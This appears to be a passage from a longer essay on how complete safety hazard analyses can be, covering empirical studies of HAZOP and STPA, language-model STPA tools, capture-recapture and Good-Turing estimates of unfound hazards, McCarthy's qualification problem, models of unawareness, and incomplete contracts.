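Contractors on British building sites write method statements that describe how they will do each job safely. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006) compares method statements from three projects with the hazards that their writers should have identified "based upon current knowledge". The writers identified at most 89.9% of these hazards on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project, and 66.5% on a project that combined railway work with general construction. At most 6.7% of the statements included every hazard they should have.

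Documents can identify most hazards on average even when very few identify all of them. Suppose a writer has a 90% chance of noticing each hazard, independently of the others, and a job has 25 hazards. The chance of noticing all of them is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. The researchers were presenting software for writing better method statements, which gave them an interest in showing that existing ones were poor. But their standard was lenient, because they counted only hazards that people in the industry already knew about.

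Researchers can also wait to see what goes wrong. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) studied a risk analysis procedure at a chemical plant while the plant was being built and operated. Taylor argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Ladkin called for much the same thing decades later.

Suokas compared several hazard analysis methods with one another and with accident reports. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, summarise his three measures and his results for HAZOP, which works through a design one property at a time.

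| Measure | What it divides | Result for HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one person or team found, by all the hazards anyone found in the experiment | 100% in only one of three studies, and as low as 50% when the count included contributing events and conditions |
| Coverage | Hazards the method found, by all those in the experiment that it is designed to find | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards the method found that also appear in accident reports, by all the hazards in those reports | 71% |

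Validity is the most informative of the three, because accidents can expose a hazard that every analyst overlooked. Coverage counts only the hazards a method was designed to find, which may be why it came out higher. Suokas also found that experience didn't guarantee a better list, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

Accident reports still contain only what has gone wrong so far, and for rare accidents that may be nothing. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) discusses a plant whose analysts predict one accident in a million years. Running the plant for 40 years without an accident would be negligible evidence that they were right. If they had overlooked a cause and the true rate were one accident in 1,000 years, the plant would still have about a 96% chance of having no accident in those 40 years, in which case the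 analysts would never learn of their mistake.

### Two companies and one defence system

Caseley worked for a research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, and Guerra and Froome for Adelard, a safety consultancy. They studied a competition in which the ministry had paid two companies to develop rival designs for the same land vehicle equipment. The companies worked from the same requirements and followed the same safety standard, using HAZOP, checklists and past experience. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three early safety tasks. An independent safety auditor compared the companies' hazard lists halfway through the competition. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end.

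| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on company 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on company 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in all | 56 | 46 |

Halfway through, company 2 had listed only 33 of the 56 hazards that the companies had found between them. Some of the differences arose because the companies were designing different products, but others look like omissions. Only one company listed excessive vibration, and only one listed inadequate ventilation. By the end, each company had at least 85% of the combined list. Caseley and colleagues think that identifying about that share early in a project may be a reasonable result, though they base this on one case and a little other work.

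The companies also disagreed about how severe the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards that appeared on both final lists. For two hazards, one company's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". The auditors usually found a reason for the differences, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs.

Analysts can disagree far more about how likely an accident is. Rae and colleagues describe exercises in which several teams received the same data about a plant and estimated the chance that a gas release would kill members of the public. The estimates often differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and in the worst case by a factor of a million. The teams chose their own methods and estimated risk rather than listing hazards, so the exercises do not show how many hazards each team missed.

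None of these studies counted environment assumptions. A team can list a hazard and still miss the assumptions that its control depends on. Any competent team analysing air traffic would list a mid-air collision, but could easily fail to record that two controllers must be on duty at night. Scores for finding hazards therefore probably overstate how well analysts find assumptions. RAND's Force XXI study counted assumptions, so it comes closer to measuring this.

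Rae and colleagues also offer indirect evidence in a list of flaws in risk assessments, which they compiled from published criticism, peer reviews of real assessments and their own experience. The flaws they consider serious enough to invalidate an assessment include ignoring events outside the system, ignoring organisational failures, and wrongly assuming that somebody will detect a problem. Specialists evidently know that analysts make these mistakes, but nobody has measured how often.

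### STPA against older methods

Leveson and her colleagues claim that STPA finds causes that older methods miss. In 2014 they compared it with the aerospace industry's standard safety process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. They reported that STPA found hazards that the standard process missed, especially ones involving software, people and operations. But Leveson invented STPA, so this comparison needs support from people with less at stake.

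Thomas mentions a more demanding kind of test, a blind study by EPRI, a research institute for the American electricity industry. It tested which of several methods could identify an accident involving high-pressure coolant injection, a system that supplies water to a nuclear reactor in an emergency. In a blind test, analysts have to find a cause without knowing that it has already led to an accident. Their own findings don't affect the standard they are measured against, as they do when researchers combine everyone's lists. However, Thomas gives no result, and a single accident shows only whether a method found one particular cause.

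EPRI also sponsored a comparison of six hazard analysis methods for digital control systems in nuclear plants. According to a summary from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the presenters concluded that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several, mainly event trees, STPA and two forms of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part can fail and what would happen next. If they are right, it is more useful to ask which combination of methods leaves the fewest gaps than which method is best.

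The most carefully designed trial is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), from the University of Stuttgart. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students in fault trees, FMEA and STPA and divided them at random into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS), and wrote safety requirements for the software. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, so that it could not reuse what it had learned about a system when it moved to the next method.

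| Average per session | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA produced the most requirements, and the difference was statistically significant. It also took the most time. The groups using STPA worked for almost the full two hours of their sessions and might have found more requirements with more time.

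The first row shows how much each method produced, not how much it missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three, and the three averages add up to exactly 100%. They would add up to more if two methods had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. So either no two groups ever wrote the same requirement for the same system, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, three groups that each found every requirement would have scored 33% each.

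The second row avoids this problem, since several methods can find the same type of requirement. STPA's lead over FMEA is much smaller in that row. Some of the types also came from Leveson's own classification of what can go wrong in a control loop, which may have favoured STPA. Each group handed in one joint list per session, so there were only three lists for each method. The experiment is fair evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA, but it doesn't show that experts would overlook fewer assumptions.

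### STPA with language models

Language models make it easy to run STPA many times, and developers have begun to build tools around them. Most trials measure how many of a model's suggestions are good. That matters to the engineers who have to read them, but a list of only good suggestions can still omit the most important one.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues tested their own software with GPT-4o. They gave the software the control structure for aircraft brakes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

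The second figure is hard to accept. The researchers had also given the model some hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, including one about a satellite that could not send back scientific data, which is irrelevant to designing aircraft brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

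In a smaller part of their study, they asked the model which hazards could lead to which losses in five examples from the handbook. The model found every link the handbook lists and at least one it leaves out: exposing a non-patient to radiation could injure that person. Even a reference list written by the method's own experts can be incomplete, so a low score against such a list may partly reflect the list's mistakes.

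Where researchers have compared models with people, the models have usually missed things.

- *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from an MIT workshop, compares ChatGPT's analysis of a satellite with results from earlier human practitioners. ChatGPT never found some of the items on their list, however often the presenters repeated the exercise.
- Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, used a structured procedure to guide a model through an example from manufacturing. The results were better than those of an ordinary language model and took experts less time than a workshop, but they were less complete than a list by experts alone.
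- *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process* compares worksheets from four models with one that an expert had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity. A model with a perfect score would have left out everything that the expert left out.

Many of these trials used older models, so the scores may understate what current models can do. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) asked models to apply STPA to the researchers' own analysis tool and checked the results against 21 principles for the tool's behaviour. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the principles, and a weaker pair recovered 12.

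Their tool also prevents the model from skipping a combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The program creates an empty slot for each combination, and the model has to fill it or explain why it does not apply. But the model also writes the control structure, so the slots cover only the controllers and commands it included. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, and a list of 183 can look exhaustive even when a whole controller is missing. Carlucci and colleagues advise treating their model-generated loss scenarios as candidates, not as a complete list.

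### Estimating what two searches both missed

When two teams search for the same things, the overlap between their lists can indicate how many both missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then later catch more and see how many have marks.

Suppose the first catch is 40 fish and the second is 30, of which 20 have marks. Two thirds of the second catch had been caught before. If that catch is typical of the lake, the 40 marked fish are about two thirds of the population, which must be about 60. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ things and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

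N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If two teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unfound.

Caseley and colleagues applied this formula to the two defence companies. Halfway through the competition, the estimate was 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards, of which the companies had found 56. At the end, the estimate was 40 × 41 / 35, or about 46.9, and they had found 46. Taken at face value, the final estimate implies that the companies together had missed about one hazard.

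That is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so that a hazard one team has found is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's list. Caseley and colleagues are more confident in their comparison because the companies had the same requirements, the same standard, similar techniques and analysts of similar ability. These similarities do make the comparison fairer, but they also make it more likely that both companies overlooked the same hazards, which the formula can't detect.

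Suppose the two teams in the example share a blind spot. Both look only at the equipment, so neither can find 25 further hazards that arise from how managers arrange night shifts. The teams still find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is now 85, and 35 hazards remain unfound instead of 10.

The estimate can also be too low when every hazard could have been found but some are much harder to notice than others. The next example has 100 hazards, half easy and half hard to notice, and the teams work independently within each half.

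| | Hazards that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 35 | 25 |

Using the last row, the teams would estimate 50 × 35 / 25 = 70 hazards. They have found 60, so they would expect 10 more, but there are really 40. The estimate is too low because both lists consist mainly of easy hazards and so overlap a great deal. Separate estimates for easy and hard hazards would both be right, but only if somebody knew which were which. The estimate for the hard ones would also depend on a single shared hazard. If the teams had happened to share two, it would have fallen from 50 to 25, and if they had shared none, the formula would have divided by zero.

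Other problems make the estimate too high by reducing the overlap between the two teams' lists. If one team uses STPA and the other uses fault trees, they may find different kinds of hazard and share few. The formula also requires both teams to be searching for the same set of hazards. The defence companies were designing different products, so some hazards that appeared on only one list may have existed in only one design.

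An auditor also has to decide which hazards on the two lists are the same. One defence company listed "human error", while the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. These could count as one match, three matches or none. Different auditors compared the lists halfway through and at the end, so some of the rise from 22 shared hazards to 35 may come from differences in their judgment.

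Tetteh and colleagues met an extreme form of this problem when comparing the output of different language models. Their first program matched items by label, so it reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. They replaced it with one that compared words, but a check based on meaning found matches for a further 43 to 61% of the items. A difference that large would badly distort an estimate. If two models each list 100 unsafe control actions, the estimated total is about 333 when 30 match and 125 when 80 match.

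Independence is especially easy to lose when people work with a language model. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an engineer who reads a model's list first will tend to think in its categories, spend most of her effort (an estimated 60 to 70%) checking its entries, and doubt any hazard she found that the model missed. The argument is theoretical, but the paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. If the engineer's list resembles the model's for these reasons, the overlap will be large and the number of unfound hazards will seem small.

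The remedy is for people and models to search separately before comparing their lists. Siddique recommends considering this arrangement because it avoids most of the effects on the engineer's thinking. Capture-recapture would not have worked for the assurance case at CERN because the experts commented on a list that the team had already written. Even if two language models search separately, they may have learned from much the same published examples and so miss the same things.

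Teams are likely to share blind spots, so capture-recapture is better at showing that they missed many hazards than that they missed few. If two similar teams' lists overlap little, even after allowing for differences in wording and design, both teams have probably missed a lot and should keep looking. If the lists are nearly identical, the teams may have found almost everything, or both may have missed the same hazards.

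### Estimating the chance that the next case is new

Capture-recapture compares lists. Developers of self-driving cars have a different kind of evidence, a long record of encounters on the road, and they want to know how often the car will meet a kind that is not in the record. I. J. Good published a simple answer in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared only once:

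P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of cases, and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose a car has recorded 20 encounters.

| Kind of encounter | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 9 |
| A pedestrian crosses | 6 |
| A cyclist swerves | 3 |
| A mattress lies in the road | 1 |
| A horse has escaped | 1 |

Two kinds have appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 2/20 = 10%. If we remove each encounter in turn, the other 19 include one of the same kind for every car, pedestrian and cyclist, but not for the mattress or the horse. Two of the 20 encounters would therefore have been of a new kind to somebody who had seen the other 19, and the next encounter should be of a new kind about as often.

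The formula gives the probability that an encounter will be of a new kind, but it doesn't show how many new kinds there are or how dangerous they are. The 10% could consist of two fairly common kinds or thousands of very rare ones. Even if the probability is only 0.1%, a fleet of cars that has a million encounters a day will have about 1,000 a day that are of kinds not in the record.

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers a similar problem. It deals with dangers that arise although nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera that is working as designed. The standard distinguishes between known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers can test the known ones and redesign the car. They have to search for the unknown ones, for instance by driving on public roads or varying conditions in a simulator, until they can argue that the remaining risk is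 acceptable. The Good-Turing estimate can help them judge how much a search has left to find, although they would still have to work out how much of that is hazardous.

In an even simpler, related check, the developers stop adding to their catalogue of scenarios, collect a fresh set of encounters and count how many don't fit. If all of n independent encounters fit, they can be 95% confident that the chance of an encounter not fitting is below about 3/n. After 3,000 encounters that all fit, the limit is about one in 1,000. To lower it to one in a million, they would need three million.

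Both calculations depend on how finely the developers divide the encounters. If they had counted a pedestrian crossing in fog as a separate kind, and one of the six pedestrians had crossed in fog, the Good-Turing estimate would have risen to 3/20 = 15%. If they had put every encounter in the single category "obstacle", the estimate would have been zero. Therefore a catalogue can look complete because its categories are too broad to separate safe encounters from dangerous ones.

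Analysts could use the same formula on assumptions. Suppose they interview ten people separately about what a plan relies on. They hear assumptions mentioned 60 times in all, and 15 assumptions come up only once. The chance that the next mention will be new is then roughly 15/60 = 25%, so it is too early to stop interviewing. The estimate is rough because each person's answers are related. It also holds only if the next people interviewed are like the first ten. If all ten are engineers, it doesn't cover what a night-shift nurse or a competitor would add.

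The equivalent for cars is that the encounters have to be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the car. A thousand encounters recorded on one rainy afternoon provide much less information than a thousand from different days, and no amount of driving in a desert city will show how often the car will meet something new in snow. The frequencies of different encounters also have to stay stable. When a city permits electric scooters, they can become common within weeks even if the record contains none. The car itself may cause such a change. If pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always stop for them, they may start stepping into the road without looking, and the developers will then need new data to estimate how often the car will meet something new.

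## Whether the list can be closed when the environment includes people and institutions

Pedestrians who learn to step out in front of self-driving cars make an old assumption false, and developers cannot observe the habit until the cars are on the road. Cases like this suggest that analysts can never close the list of a system's environment assumptions, which would mean finding every assumption that matters and knowing that none is missing. People who say so may have any of three claims in mind:

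- **The list is endless.** However many assumptions analysts write down, somebody can always add another.
- **Nobody can know that the list is finished.** It may be short, and the analysts may even have found everything on it, but they have no way to tell.
- **The list keeps changing.** Even a complete list would go out of date as people adapt to the system and to one another.

None of these claims implies the others. The even numbers are endless, but one rule covers them all. Police may have caught every member of a gang without being sure of it. A telephone directory can be complete on the day it comes out and wrong a week later. Analysts would also need a different remedy for each: a rule that covers endless cases, a longer search, and regular updates.

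### Endless conditions for crossing a river

The computer scientist John McCarthy encountered the problem of the endless list in the 1970s, when he was trying to represent common sense in logic. A program that plans a river crossing by rowboat needs to represent the conditions under which the plan will work. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. However many conditions the programmer writes down, anyone can think of another, and a program that had to check them all would never finish planning the crossing. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

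*Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1996, the online version of a paper from the late 1970s) proposed letting the program jump to a conclusion. If nothing in its facts would stop the boat from working, the program concludes that nothing will. McCarthy calls this a conjecture that the program's facts include "all the relevant facts". The program can act on the conjecture at once or first look for more facts that might change the plan.

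People make the same jump without noticing. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, McCarthy discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy imagines somebody who suggests walking upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. Anyone who solves it in the usual way has assumed that only the things in the description matter.

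In this kind of reasoning, unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion. In the textbook example of reverse thrust, W was that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is on the runway. If an engineer adds that this aircraft is on the runway with its wheels still, the premises contradict one another and the proof is worthless. Suppose W is instead that the wheels turn unless something prevents it, and the program assumes by default that nothing does. The new fact then only cancels the conclusion that the wheels are turning.

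McCarthy's argument shows that no list of named conditions can guarantee that an action will succeed. A single general condition, such as "nothing prevents the boat from working", covers everything, but the only way to check it is to cross the river. The difficulty is therefore finding conditions that are both complete and possible to check in advance. The list of named conditions is endless even for a boat and a river, so people and institutions are not the cause.

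### Assumptions that expire

Meir Lehman, who studied how IBM produced software in the 1960s, made a similar claim about programs. Some programs, such as one that calculates square roots, only have to meet a mathematical definition. Others, which Lehman called E-type, do a job in the real world, such as paying a company's staff. The world has unlimited properties and a program is finite, so the programmers leave almost everything out, and they assume that each thing they leave out will not matter.

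Counted this way, the number of assumptions is unlimited but not very interesting. Payroll software relies on the phase of the moon not affecting salaries, and nobody needs to write that down. Lehman's more important observation is that the assumptions embedded in E-type software tend to become invalid as the world around it changes. A biography from Middlesex University describes this as the basis of his 1988 Software Uncertainty Principle. Suppose the payroll software relies on every employee working in a single country. If some staff later start working from home abroad, the software may deduct the wrong taxes, although nobody has altered it.

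This means that engineers have to keep checking a list of assumptions, even if it was complete when they wrote it. Lehman's observation doesn't show how often such changes are dangerous, since an outdated assumption may cause only a wrong payslip.

People, unlike the weather, can add a further difficulty by responding to the list itself. Suppose a tax office notices that most fraudulent claims are for more than £10,000, and starts to audit every claim above that amount. Once this becomes known, fraudsters will claim £9,900. The assumption that fraudulent claims are large was true when the analysts recorded it, but became false because the office acted on it. The analysts can update it, but the fraudsters can respond again. The statistical estimates of unfound cases also become unreliable here, because they require the frequencies of different cases to be stable.

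### Disagreement about what counts as a loss

A list of assumptions can also be hard to close because people want different things from the system. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) call social policy problems "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science has developed to deal with. They argue that nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and that a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good to judge a policy against. Planners also have no natural stopping point, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

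People who disagree about the requirement will need different lists of assumptions. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre. If the aim is to reduce traffic, the plan depends on the assumption that people will drive there less because of the charge. If the city also wants to avoid harming low-paid night workers, the plan also depends on the assumption that buses run at night. An analyst who knows only the first aim has no reason to ask about buses, and could honestly report that her list is complete.

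This is a good reason to record who chose the losses in a hazard analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis must fail. Rittel and Webber themselves allow that we can talk about "optimal solutions" to a social problem if we impose severe qualifications first. Analysts do something similar when they agree on a list of losses before they start, which is easier for some losses than for others. In Walkerton, residents and the utility disagreed about how much the water should taste of chlorine, but nobody thought deaths from contaminated water were acceptable.

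### What an unaware person cannot know

The claim that nobody can know the list is finished seems to have mathematical support. Economists usually represent what people know with a state-space model, which lists every state the world could be in and specifies which states a person considers possible in each one. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proves that such models cannot represent a person's being unaware of a possibility.

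The main example is based on Sherlock Holmes. Watson is in a house with a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at canine ones.

| What happens in the night | What Watson hears | What he then considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A man breaks in | The dog barks | A man broke in |
| A dog gets in | The cat howls | A dog got in |
| Nobody gets in | Nothing | Any of the three |

Holmes would infer from the silence that nobody broke in, but Watson doesn't make that inference. On a quiet night, Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because he still considers a break-in possible, in which case he would know of it. Several economists had taken this combination as a sign that such a model could represent unawareness.

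Dekel and colleagues show that it leads to an absurd result. In the model, the statement "Watson is unaware of the possibility of a man" is true exactly when the night is quiet. Watson never knows that the night was quiet, but he always knows that he doesn't know it, so he is aware of the possibility of a quiet night. Because the model cannot distinguish a quiet night from Watson's being unaware of the man, it implies that he is aware of his own unawareness of the man.

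Their theorem shows that this is not a peculiarity of one example. They mention a contingency that the economist Oliver Hart did not foresee when he was planning his own house: city regulations might forbid him to put the driveway where he wanted it. Let E be the event that the regulations forbid the driveway. Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about unawareness:

1. Someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that he doesn't know it.
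2. Nobody ever knows that he is unaware of E in particular.
3. Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Write U(E) for the set of states in which the homeowner is unaware of E, K for "he knows", ¬ for "not", and Ω for the set of all states. The symbol ⊆ means that every state in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The proof fits on one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω)

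The first step is the third assumption, and the second step applies the first assumption to the event of being unaware of E. By the second assumption, "the homeowner does not know that he is unaware of E" is true in every state, which gives the last step. So in any state where he is unaware of the regulations, he fails to know something that is true in every state. But in standard models everyone knows whatever is true in every state, so he cannot be unaware of the regulations in any state.

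A standard model uses a single list of states to describe the world as both the modeller and the homeowner see it, so if the modeller's list includes regulations about driveways, the homeowner's does too. To represent the homeowner's unawareness, the modeller needs to give him a less detailed list. Dekel and colleagues sketch one way to do this, using states in which a statement about the driveway is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model for several people.

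Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the theorem's proof but argue that it does not support the earlier paper's title. Some states in a model represent situations the modeller wants to describe, while others only show what somebody considers possible. If a coin lands heads and Ann hasn't seen it, the model needs a state with tails to represent her ignorance, even if the modeller is interested only in heads. Fritz and Lederman see no reason why the three assumptions should hold in states of the second kind. They give a standard model with three states in which all three assumptions hold in states of the first kind and somebody is still unaware of something.

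Fritz and Lederman also distinguish between kinds of unawareness, and this distinction is more useful for hazard analysis than the theorem. A person may not be attending to something, may lack the concepts to think of it, or may be unable to process it. In the original Holmes story, a police inspector knows what it is for a dog to do nothing, but he pays no attention to it until Holmes mentions it. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor 50 years earlier who did not foresee that a disease like AIDS could exist, and a reminder would not have helped her.

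Most of the unstated assumptions that later caused accidents seem to be like the inspector's. Pilots knew about aquaplaning, and the designers of the anti-theft device for rental cars presumably knew that ferries move. STPA's questions and a colleague's objections can draw attention to facts like these, but they can do little about a danger nobody has a concept of.

The theorem concerns how to model what somebody knows, so it doesn't rule out a complete list of assumptions. A team could be aware of everything that matters. But the theorem gives a reason to distrust a risk model in which the probabilities of the listed scenarios add up to 100%, because that leaves no room for scenarios the team is unaware of. Dekel and colleagues think it plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, although he can't know what. A team can likewise add an entry for "something we have not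 thought of", but it will have trouble giving that entry a probability.

### Listing only what matters

Engineers can reply that even if the list is endless, they need to write down only the assumptions that safety depends on, such as those about a rowboat's rowlocks rather than its colour. They can also cover many causes with one precaution. If everyone in the rowboat wears a life jacket and somebody on the bank holds a rope, it matters much less what goes wrong with the boat. The engineers then depend on the jackets and the rope, which they can check before anyone gets in.

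This works well as long as the engineers can tell which assumptions the system's safety depends on, but they cannot judge an assumption they haven't thought of. When the environment consists of people, an assumption that didn't matter to safety can also start to matter without any change to the system.

A factory that can buy a part from any of five suppliers may reasonably decide that it doesn't depend on any of them, but if four go out of business, it depends entirely on the last. A hospital may find out how much it relied on an experienced nurse who quietly corrected mistakes in prescriptions only when she retires. A company may record that it relies on a certain rule when it actually relies on an inspector who takes the rule seriously. Keeping a short list accurate means reconsidering what was left off it whenever suppliers, staff or officials change, which takes much of the effort the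 short list was supposed to save.

### Guarantees against anything within limits

Instead of listing events, engineers can also design a system to handle anything the environment does within stated limits. For example, TCAS is required to protect aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots, and this one limit covers infinitely many possible encounters. A controller generated by software from a realisable specification gives a similar guarantee, since it works whatever the environment does within the specification's assumptions.

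The approach can also work with people. Suppose a bank holds £100 million of its customers' money and keeps £30 million of it in cash. It can pay all withdrawals on any day when they total £30 million or less. Its managers don't need to know whether the cause is a rumour, a rival's better interest rate or a public holiday.

The protection costs more as the limit rises. If the bank earns 3 percentage points less on cash than on loans, keeping £30 million in cash costs it £0.9 million a year. To be safe against anything its customers could do, it would have to keep all £100 million in cash, which would cost £3 million a year and leave it no money to lend.

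The 30% limit is itself an assumption about the environment. An aircraft's engines and structure limit how fast it can fly, but nothing physical stops a bank's customers from withdrawing more than 30%, and they also watch one another. If they hear that the bank can pay only the first 30%, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, so knowing about the limit may cause them to exceed it.

Employers and regulated companies have similar trouble choosing a limit. A hospital can plan its rosters to cope with any two nurses on a ward being absent, but influenza or a strike could keep most of them away at once. A manufacturer can design a product to meet the strictest rules now in force anywhere, but no safety margin will help if a government bans the product. A limit also protects only against changes in the quantity it refers to, so the bank's cash would be no use if a court froze its accounts.

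### Restricting the operating conditions

Another way to shorten the list is to keep the system out of conditions that its designers can't describe. Developers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself. They might allow it only on streets they have mapped, in daylight and dry weather, below 40 miles per hour. They then don't have to list assumptions about snow and headlights. Factories do much the same when they fence off a robot, so that its designers don't have to predict how people will move near it.

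The restriction adds the assumptions that the car will detect when it has left the permitted conditions and that it will then do something safe. If snow begins to fall on a motorway, the car can't just switch itself off. If a developer restricts the car too much, customers will also have no reason to buy it.

Restrictions on people work only if somebody can enforce them. A company can restrict a machine to trained employees, but an untrained employee may borrow a colleague's password when work piles up. A trading firm can limit what it trades and how much, but it can't limit what other traders do. A stock exchange has more power because it can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, although some traders may move to another exchange. A manufacturer can choose to sell only in countries whose regulators it understands, but it gives up sales everywhere else, and a government may still change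 the rules after the factory is built.

Public services have the least freedom to choose the conditions they operate in. A water utility can't refuse to serve households that complain about chlorine. It may also be unable to keep farms away from its wells, as in Walkerton, where the municipality had no legal power to do so. Restricting the operating conditions therefore suits a private company with a new product much better than an institution that has to serve everybody.

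### Deciding who decides

Businesses have long faced the same problem in their contracts. Two firms that sign a 20-year agreement cannot list everything that might happen in that time. Economists call such a contract incomplete. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract mentions, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning something means holding the residual rights over it.

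Their simplest example is a contract between a publisher and a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't mention a second printing. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more, even if neither firm foresaw the book's success.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), asks who should hold such rights. Hart imagines a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for "pure" coal. Coal can be impure in many ways, and the contract doesn't list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The power plant would have to pay heavily to bring coal from elsewhere, so the mine can demand a high price for switching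 to cleaner coal.

The plant's owners could have foreseen that some dispute would leave them with little bargaining power against the mine, even though they could not have known it would be about ash. They could have protected themselves by building the plant at an equal distance from several mines, or by buying the mine so that they could decide which coal it produces. But buying the mine would also give its manager less reason to think of new ideas, because she would become an employee who needs permission to try them, and the owners might take part of the gain.

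Control can also change hands. Hart describes a study of contracts between start-ups and their investors. These contracts often tie control to a measure of financial performance. If a company's earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level, the investor may take control of the board, and the contract does not have to list the causes of the decline. A chemical plant could use the same arrangement. Its manager would normally be in charge, but if a storage tank went above a certain temperature, an independent safety officer would decide when production could restart, whatever had caused the heating.

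Engineers who assign authority this way no longer have to assume that they have foreseen every event, but they do have to assume that the person in charge will notice the event, act in time and want to do the right thing. That may be easier to check, for example with drills. Aviation rules let a captain deviate from them in an emergency because the rules can't cover every event. The crew of the A320 at Warsaw had no such authority over the thrust reversers, so the braking logic stayed in control during a landing for which it was unsuitable.

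The economic theory makes assumptions that safety engineers cannot rely on. Grossman and Hart assume that once an event has happened, both sides can see what the contract left out and can renegotiate at no cost. At Warsaw there was no time for that. Their model also assumes that only the parties to the contract are affected, but the people of Walkerton drank the water and had no say in the agreement between the utility and its laboratory. In a market with many competitors, there may be nobody whom everyone has authorized to decide.

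### Contracts about outcomes

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that it may not matter if the parties to a contract can't describe future events. People care about events because of what they gain or lose from them. If the parties can estimate the probabilities of their possible gains and losses, they can write a contract about those and fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, this contract leaves the parties no worse off than if they had described every event in advance.

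The difficulty is getting people to tell the truth about their gains and losses. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) shows how a contract could do this. A seller is going to develop a product for a buyer, and neither can describe it yet. Once the product exists, both will know what it is worth to the buyer, but a court will not. The buyer announces its value, and the price rises with that announced value.

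Suppose the product is worth £100 to the buyer, but he says £60 to get a lower price. The contract then works as follows, with made-up amounts:

1. The seller challenges the announcement, and the buyer pays her a fine of £50.
2. The seller offers the buyer a choice: take the product for £80, or leave it and pay nothing more.
3. If the product were really worth £60, he would leave it. Since it is worth £100, he gains £20 by taking it, and this exposes the lie.
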